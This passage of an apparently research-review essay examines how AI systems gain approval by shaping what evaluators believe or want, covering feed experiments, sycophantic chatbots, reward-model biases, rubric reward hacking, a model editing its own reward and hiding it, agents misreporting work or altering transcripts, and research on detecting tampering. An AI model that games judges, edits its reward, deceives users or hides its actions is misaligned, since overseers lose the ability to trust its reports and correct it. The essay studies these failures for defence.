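The accounts people followed explain another part. Users who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. In a chronological feed, these users would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than users who had never switched. A lasting change in someone's opinions therefore doesn't require a lasting change in what they want, because their follow list may keep supplying different information. Quitting a platform cuts off that supply, which may be why quitting has had effects when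 switching off the algorithm has not. In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Leaving it during the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, though that result missed the preregistered threshold for significance.

The ranking of policy priorities is the closest thing to a want in the table. But someone who reads more posts about crime may rank it higher because they now believe there is more of it. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of the study, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

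Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and more of them were entertainment. Such a feed could hold people's attention without changing their opinions, so the rise in engagement isn't evidence of reward.

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked people's X feeds themselves. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. It ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 X users, all Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days without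 changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in these feelings in the United States. While scrolling, people who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X.

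This is evidence of exposure, but the researchers designed the ranking themselves. Warmth is a feeling about other people and may depend on beliefs about what they are like. The study is more informative about reward, because the researchers also measured engagement. They found no significant change in either direction in time spent on X or in the number of posts, replies, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts as a whole got more than other posts. If colder feelings towards opponents made people use X more, the effect was too small for a study of this size to detect over one week.

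### Flattering assistants

A feed picks from posts that other people wrote, while an AI assistant writes its own replies, which users can rate directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how flattery affects users and the ratings they give. They first found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In Reddit disputes where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

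They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. One varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

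| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the reply's quality | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

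Flattery made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, and they rated the flattering responses more highly. This comes close to a loop in which influence raises approval and training on approval produces more influence. But the researchers randomised only the flattery, so the change in judgment may not have caused the higher ratings. Someone who enjoys agreement would give a high rating even if their opinion stayed the same. Training on these ratings would favour flattery in either case, but the change in judgment might be a side effect that doesn't raise the ratings. The experiments are therefore good evidence that outputs which change people can score higher, but weaker evidence that the change causes the higher scores.

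The size of the effect depends on the comparison. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other chatbot to treat them as the opposite. Part of the gap between the two may therefore come from the second chatbot's criticism. They acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

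Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this AI or a flattering one. Those who used the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions in their experiments, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that flattery caused all of the earlier gap.

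A chatbot's apparent effect can depend on what it is compared with. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with a baseline chatbot moderated people's leanings relative to a control group, while conversations with a more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect. Compared with the baseline chatbot, however, the sycophantic one left people with stronger leanings.

### Did flattery change what people wanted?

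People's judgment that they were in the right is closer to a belief than to a want, and their willingness to apologise may follow from it. The flattering model's higher ratings may also rest on a false belief. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on their judgment. However, they weren't told that the AI would have taken their side whatever they had done.

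In the live-chat experiment, the researchers told participants at the end that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance. Participants had already given all their ratings by then. Asking for the ratings again afterwards would have been a simple full-information check.

Online discussions of ChatGPT offer an informal version of that check. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who noticed the flattery decided the model's feedback was meaningless, and some lost confidence in work it had praised. Others knew about the flattery and still valued it, for example as emotional support. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of users, but their reactions suggest that disclosure would remove the extra approval for some users and not for others.

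Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring what people want. They asked people how inclined they were to seek personal advice from an AI and from close friends and family. For three weeks, 1,364 US participants either talked every other day to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. Participants' preference for friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. Those with the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Flattery had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how understood others made them feel, or their intellectual humility.

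People's inclination to ask an AI for advice can still depend on how good they believe the advice will be. In a statistical analysis of what might explain the shift, feeling understood accounted for about 59% of it and finding the conversations helpful for about 48%. These two factors overlap, and the researchers didn't vary either one separately. The analysis suggests that people were drawn by how the conversations felt, but it doesn't rule out a mistaken belief about the conversations' value.

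The three weeks also provide a rough test of whether flattery earns higher ratings over time by making people easier to please. Each AI kept the same instructions throughout and remembered nothing from earlier conversations, so if flattery had this effect, ratings of the flattering AI should have risen. People did feel increasingly understood, but their ratings of helpfulness and their mood after each conversation did not rise. The feeling of being understood grew faster with the flattering AI than with the neutral one, but it grew with both, so some of the increase probably came from familiarity with talking to a chatbot.

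In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose the AI they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. Participants spent only a few minutes with each AI, so their choices probably reflect a taste for affirmation they already had. An assistant can win their approval by satisfying that taste, without changing what they want.

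More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with one of four versions of an AI and rated it on five-point scales. They gave the objective version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. But the baseline version's ratings for respect and trust did not differ significantly from those of the two sycophantic versions. Training on such ratings would discourage objectivity but would do little to make the baseline AI more flattering.

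Longer contact with a chatbot doesn't always measurably change people either. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot experience, and the version made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

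### Training on simulated users

None of these experiments trained a model on the ratings it received. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to simulate users who gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They trained it on the simulated feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

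| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user already wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even the most extreme views |
| Travel booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
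| Advice on a risky action | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |

The assistant's behavior resembles a plan to change the user in order to get better ratings later only in the advice setting. The simulated user starts out undecided, tries the risky action, has a good experience and then rates the rest of the conversation more generously. But the assistant achieved this partly by withholding information, which influences the user's beliefs. The booking assistant gave its users a false picture, and the assistants in the other two settings told users what they already wanted to hear. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic.

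They found that the assistant's behaviour could also depend on the user. In the therapy setting, they divided the simulated users into a "gameable" group, which rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group that preferred sound advice. The users' background descriptions made gameable users seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave normal advice to everyone else. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say that the gameable users were gullible, so the assistant could learn from other cues.

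The assistant had learned which users would reward encouragement. These users wanted encouragement from the start, so the assistant hadn't changed what they wanted. But a system that can pick out susceptible people has an advantage if it can also change what they want. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. An assistant with a record of past conversations has much more information about its user.

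Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect the problem. The researchers ran the trained models on existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. This is probably because benchmarks use the same general questions for every model, while these models misbehaved only when a conversation contained particular cues. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

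Asking another language model to read the conversations worked better on the blatant behaviour in the therapy and political settings than on the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings, where it often failed. When the researchers used such a model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

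The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The model nearly always defended harmful encouragement as good for the user, and in some cases it openly supported deceiving users for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this model's reasoning.

These results are from 2024 models. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but current systems are much more capable and have different safety training. They also tried optimising over as many as ten steps, which should in theory allow more influence, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. None of the studies discussed here repeats the experiment with a current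 model, or with real users whose ratings train the model.

### Evidence of selection

None of these studies shows a deployed system choosing outputs because they change what people want. The results with real people all have a simpler explanation. X's algorithm may promote conservative activists because their posts get immediate engagement, and Gauthier and colleagues say the algorithm's effects may also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Assistants may flatter people because people like flattery as soon as they read it. In both cases, the system could change its users without gaining anything from the change.

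Williams and colleagues' advice setting comes closest to selection, but they specified that the simulated users would become more generous after trying the risky action. As with Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, retraining the assistant without that effect would be a cleaner test.

Such a test is harder to run on a commercial system. Piccardi and colleagues showed that outsiders can rerank a platform's feed without its cooperation, but outsiders can't retrain the platform's algorithm. A feed that ranks posts by today's clicks could show people exactly the same posts as one that has learned to increase their taste for outrage, so an experiment that randomises only the users couldn't distinguish the two.

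## What changes when the evaluator is itself an AI model?

Researchers can save a model's preferences, restore them later and ask the same question again, which they can't do with a person. Models now do much of the grading in AI training. Some are the reward models used in RLHF. Others are language-model judges, general-purpose models that developers instruct to score answers, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). Rubrics have extended reinforcement learning from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, to creative writing and health advice. Model judges also supply many of the comparisons that train reward models, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes, so a judge's faults can pass into the reward model.

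### Beliefs and wants in a model judge

The approval formula carries over if "beliefs" and "wants" are shorthand for what determines the score. They don't imply that a judge has experiences.

| | Human evaluator | Reward model | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees (o) | Logs, reports, demonstrations | The prompt and the answer | The prompt, the answer and often a record of the agent's actions |
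| What the evaluator wants (θ) | Preferences | Weights, fitted to comparisons | Weights and instructions, such as a rubric |
| What can change θ | Persuasion, habit, experience | Retraining on new comparisons | Retraining or new instructions |

An AI judge's beliefs can be wrong in the same way as a manager's. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's account of its work, and not the recorded events, can change the verdict. A full-information check works only if the evaluator can use the information, and a judge model may not be able to. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell agents' real successes from false ones. Each judge's score was the chance that it ranked a random real success above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On one benchmark, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full specification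 of the task.

A reward model's values come partly from the existing language model that developers train further to create it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as an answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

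A language-model judge receives both instructions and evidence as text, which blurs the distinction between shaping what it believes and shaping what it wants. An answer containing text that reads like an instruction could change what the judge rewards, but only for that evaluation, since the judge's weights stay the same.

### Biases the judge already has

A system can also raise its score without misleading or changing the judge. If the judge already overrates long answers, the system can write longer ones. The earlier split of excess approval into false beliefs and changed wants then gives zero for both parts, because the judge has seen the whole answer and its wants are the same as at the start. Finding the bias requires comparing the judge with a different evaluator.

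Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and model preferences for five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, then collected choices from people, four reward models and three language-model judges. On average, the features correlated +0.36 with a trained reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disliked what the reward model favoured. Across all the features, models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The language-model judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

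Part of the cause was a slight imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models turned this into a much stronger preference, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Further training on examples that penalised the features cut average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, but slightly increased it for flattery and list formatting. The study covers single questions in English and models from 2025 or earlier.

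These biases matter more once a system is trained on the biased scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. True quality is normally unknown, so they added their own bias, a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, a small model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus.

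The model learned to exploit some biases much sooner than others. In the instruction-following task, certain favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the model was exploiting them by about step 116. Self-praise was more common in failed answers, and the model didn't exploit it until about step 478. The model learns to use a favoured feature faster when it accompanies good work, because training rewards both together.

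In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. They trained a model against one judge and had three stronger judges grade the same answers. At each checkpoint, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three stronger judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
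|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge might, for example, give credit for a claim that the answer only implied. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors like this as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and throughout training. The model was leading the judge to make more of the errors it already made, with no sign that it had changed the judge.

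Some of these errors are false beliefs about what an answer contains, even though the judge has read all of it. Others come from the rubric. With the strong judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while evaluators without a rubric preferred the original model's. The training had made answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. This can happen because, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, an answer can fail an essential criterion and still get full reward if the rubric omits that criterion.

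The comparison judges can be wrong too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) allows for this by grading the same answers with two judges every 20 training steps and counting only a widening gap between their scores as evidence that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. It ignores the size of the gap because a uniformly generous judge shifts its scores by a constant.

### How a model can bias its own reward model

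A reward model's preferences can change when developers train it on new comparisons. In RLHF, the language model being trained usually writes the answers being compared, and the comparisons record which answer the evaluator preferred but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that if the language model's biased answers are also its better ones, evaluators will choose them for their quality, and the reward model will learn to favour the bias as well.

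Researchers built a model that, when a prompt contained the ordinary phrase "can you", tended to write either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When twenty people judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

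Given two otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings had the opposite preference, choosing the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time.

Training against that reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, raised the share from 20% to 60% when N was 16. It also amplified all nine other biases tested, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

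The changed reward model only partly explained the increase in bias. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with four independent reward models that, in matched pairs, gave lower scores to answers containing the word "AI". The bias still grew, because these reward models picked the better answers and those were also the biased ones. To isolate the effect of the changed reward model, the researchers trained two models in which bias was not linked to quality against reward models built from the biased comparisons. Mentions of AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The reward model's new preference therefore increases bias on its own, but by much less than in the main experiment.

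How much the bias grew depended on how much better the biased answers were. When they were only slightly better, best-of-N sampling raised the bias from 11.0% to 33.2%, and when they were no better, the bias didn't rise. Three types of reward model designed to resist this kind of error didn't solve the problem. With one, the bias reached 100%, and the other two limited it to 59% and 67% but lost much of the improvement in quality.

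### Does tampering require intention?

The experiment doesn't depend on the model's intentions, and Hahm and colleagues point out that the model doesn't need to know it is being trained. In the terms used earlier, the model's answers change the reward model (exposure), and the changed reward model scores similar answers higher (reward). There is no selection, because the effect on the reward model isn't why the model writes biased answers. The model would write them whatever the developers did with the comparisons.

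"Tampering" is therefore a misleading word for the basic effect, though a model that understood its training could use the same effect on purpose to preserve a trait, by pairing it with its best answers. The researchers deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The jargon result suggests that milder links do arise, since a slight association in people's choices became a strong preference in reward models.

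### From flattery to editing the reward

A model with access to its reward function could directly change what the function rewards. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports how often this happened in Denison and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier. The researchers trained a model on tasks that began with flattery and became more serious, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward, which none of the tasks had trained it to do.

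It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never did in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't eliminate it, and ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference.

These rates are weak evidence of how other models behave. The researchers chose tasks that rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space for planning. Hahm and colleagues add that the files the model edited were not used in its actual training. Anthropic made no claim about how often the models then in use would behave this way.

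Later work has used more realistic training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to game its rewards, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's production process. The model learned to game the tasks and then misbehaved in other settings, including by attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts corrected its behaviour in chat, but not when it worked as an agent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, reported some of the same effect outside Anthropic's systems. These results make it harder to dismiss the earlier experiment as a product of artificial tasks, but they don't revise the 0.14% figure, because sabotage and reward editing are different behaviours.

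### Freezing, copying and comparing judges

The most important difference from a human evaluator is that developers can freeze a model judge's weights. A person may change while reading thousands of answers. A system training against a frozen judge can mislead it or exploit its biases, but can't change its lasting preferences without gaining access to the judge's weights or instructions.

Freezing the judge also preserves all its faults. *CARE* (2026) therefore recommends updating rubrics during training as models find ways to exploit them. Some developers similarly collect new human feedback periodically and retrain the reward model. But each time an update draws on the system's own answers, those answers can influence the judge again. An update may also come too late to correct a bias. When Hahm and colleagues repeatedly added new comparisons, the share in which both answers were biased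 rose from 3.12% to 64.52% by the fifth round. Such comparisons can't teach a reward model to prefer an unbiased answer. The bias grew more slowly in that round, but the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

The full-information check is cleaner with an AI judge because developers can copy the judge. They can give one copy the agent's report and another copy the report with a full record of events. Neither verdict can influence the other, and running each copy several times shows how much the scores vary by chance. People in the face-swapping experiments gave wrong accounts of their earlier choices, but developers don't have to rely on an AI judge's account because they can run the earlier version again.

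That earlier version also supplies the original wants, θ₀, which are so hard to recover when the evaluator is a person. Scoring the same answers with the old and new weights measures how far the judge's preferences have moved. Christian and colleagues' method extends this comparison to every word in the vocabulary. The comparison can't establish which version is better, since the old weights had biases of their own and developers may have intended some of the changes.

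To find out how much of the change in the judge came from the system in training, developers could train a second copy of the old judge on comparisons between another model's answers. This copy would serve as a baseline without that system's influence. Developers can't run the same test on a manager who has already spent six months working with the agent, because they can't make a copy of the manager from before that work began.

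## Which kind of influence is easier to detect?

An auditor who suspects the pipeline agent of winning approval improperly has to notice that something has changed, trace the change to the agent, and judge the change illegitimate. If the agent deleted log lines, the auditor can see that the log doesn't match the records. The server may show which account edited the log, and few people would defend the edit. If the agent instead persuaded the manager to want something different, the log matches the records and the manager is content. All three tasks are then harder, because the auditor has to compare what the manager wants now with what the manager would have wanted without the agent's influence.

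### Spot checks and independent sensors

A spot check compares a random sample of the work with what the evaluator believes about it. If 5% of a database's records are wrong, an auditor who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. The number of checks needed depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the size of the database. If one record in a thousand is wrong, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

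These figures hold only if the agent can't predict which records the auditor will pick, and the auditor can recognise a bad one. Recognising errors takes longer as the work gets harder. Comparing a customer record with its source may take a minute, while a specialist may need days to check a proof. Running tests isn't always enough either, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators ran them and still approved faulty programs.

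Checking what the agent did can take much less effort than checking the work. When Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs after opening one, a list of opened files was enough to refute the claim. But such a list is also a sensor, and an agent may try to alter it, as some agents did with their transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. In the causal diagrams, an audit is independent if the agent's action can affect the auditor's reading only through what happened, s. An audit is not independent if the auditor queries the records with software that the agent maintains.

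Arms inspectors have a similar problem, because a country hiding nuclear material might tamper with the inspectors' radiation detectors. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes one countermeasure. Inspectors run a detector at many random combinations of settings, keep the readings as a signature, and compare another detector of the same type against it. The comparison has to allow for differences caused by manufacturing and wear.

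Having several sensors helps less if one party controls them all. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports tests with false data in a network that measures pedestrian traffic. When the compromised sensors agreed with one another, detectors that looked only for statistical irregularities did much worse. Every method also detected an error that grew over thirty days late, because the error in any single hour was smaller than the normal variation. A false belief can therefore develop as gradually as a change in someone's tastes.

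### Can auditors use what the system knows?

An agent that plans to tamper with a camera probably internally represents the fact that the camera will be wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such facts. In their example, a model predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, and a planner picks the plan with the best-looking result. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the cameras.

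*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that asking a model what really happened, and training it on questions whose answers people know, could produce either of two things. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would infer from the limited evidence. Both give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly, so training on those cases doesn't determine which one the model becomes. Christiano and colleagues tried more elaborate strategies and argued that none solved the problem. A "builder" proposed each strategy, and a "breaker" looked for a case where it fails. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

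*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a narrower version of the problem experimentally. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes "Diamond". All three are positive in both a "real positive", where the diamond is still there, and a "fake positive", where it is gone. For example, the protector may have rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description, and the robber may then have left a rock of the same hardness in the diamond's place.

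The detector learns from a trusted set of simple programs, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set containing unlabelled fakes. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on the true labels, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

One technique for detecting tampering uses attempts that only partly succeeded. If two measurements are positive and one is negative, something has probably interfered with them. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can learn to recognise such cases and then look for similar activity when all the measurements agree.

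Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On a dataset of stories about an AI that might fool its auditors about its profits, the probe for signs of tampering did best, but it fell far short of the nearly perfect model trained on true labels. The simple baselines beat the new techniques on the dataset closest to developers' actual problems, which contained programs with test cases. Roger and colleagues planted the tampering themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probes would work against a system that had learned to tamper.

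ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which is to find the normal reason why a diamond appears on camera and flag any case where it appears for another reason. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, explains the obstacles. An AI might protect the diamond with a method that never occurred in the training examples. The detector would then raise a false alarm, because the diamond would be safe for an unusual reason.

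ARC proposed detecting tampering by asking what would happen if only half of a plan's steps were carried out. An honest plan might then let the robber take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree with each other. If the plan involved tampering, one camera might show a diamond while another showed an empty vault. However, an AI could avoid this test by hiring people to do the tampering. The test could also flag an honest AI that was protecting the cameras from a robber, because the cameras would disagree if it protected only half of them. According to the essay, ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm.

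More recent experiments provide good evidence that models can contain knowledge their answers don't reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" whenever researchers asked whether an argument was valid, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe of its internal activity scored 0.964 on the same trials. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers prompted a model to conceal answers it knew. As the model gave its wrong answers more confidently, the score of a detector based only on its outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the score of one based on its internal activity stayed near 0.95.

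The researchers knew the right answers in both experiments, but Christiano and colleagues posed the problem for cases where nobody does. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that anomaly detectors worked well on some tasks but not all. The test models can also make detection too easy. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that a longer conversation might have been enough to uncover the secrets its models were trained to keep.

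### Would the evaluator notice a changed preference?

If a manager's standards have changed, the manager will sincerely report being satisfied and pass the full-information check. An auditor might hope the manager would at least notice the change. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether people who have just expressed a preference notice when someone misreports it.

Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. Four times, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. In 91% of these 200 trials, they didn't point out the swap, and 39 participants never did. In 21% of the trials, their reasons came from the answer they had rejected. In another 34.5%, their reasons fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered what they liked without noticing the swap.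 Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 91% includes trials from people who had suspicions. The page also showed only one answer, while professional rating platforms often show both.

The swap changed the record of a preference, which is not the same as changing the preference. But Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote.

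Wu also had fifteen AI models judge 200 pairs of answers, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted the false report no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Some of the models relied on seeing their own written reasons. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in one of them, DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models rarely accepted the false report with or without written reasons.

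Open disagreement was far more effective. In another condition, Wu reported each model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%, although they could usually recall their original choice.

Models also rarely report changes to their own words. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 models while the models were writing them. Every model then assigned lower probabilities to the words in the text, but almost none could say what had happened. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

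### Would standard statistics reveal it?

To see whether reward models show signs of altered preferences, Wu reversed 10% to 50% of the labels in a public collection of 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Wu then measured the average gap between each model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it in the larger one.

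Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons where it agrees with people's choices. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if people prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, its score is two points higher. Reversing one-sixth of the labels lowers that rate to about 75% and the lead to 1.1 points. The reward model still ranks the same answer first, so its accuracy barely changes even though the gap has nearly halved.

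With half of the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The chosen answer's score still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching that score would have seen apparent progress.

Wu could detect even 10% corruption with other statistical tests, but these required several reward models or one known to be clean. Wu's main experiment reversed labels at random, whereas an approval-seeking system would push preferences in a particular direction, so the exact percentages may not apply to such a system. The results also depended on which labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact.

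### Finding out what people would have wanted

Detecting changed preferences in people also requires a baseline without the AI. One way to create this baseline is to withhold the system from a random group of users. Comparing the groups can both reveal a change and trace it to the system, because the system is the only systematic difference between them. Gauthier and colleagues found effects of about 0.12 standard deviations on X users' attitudes. A simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

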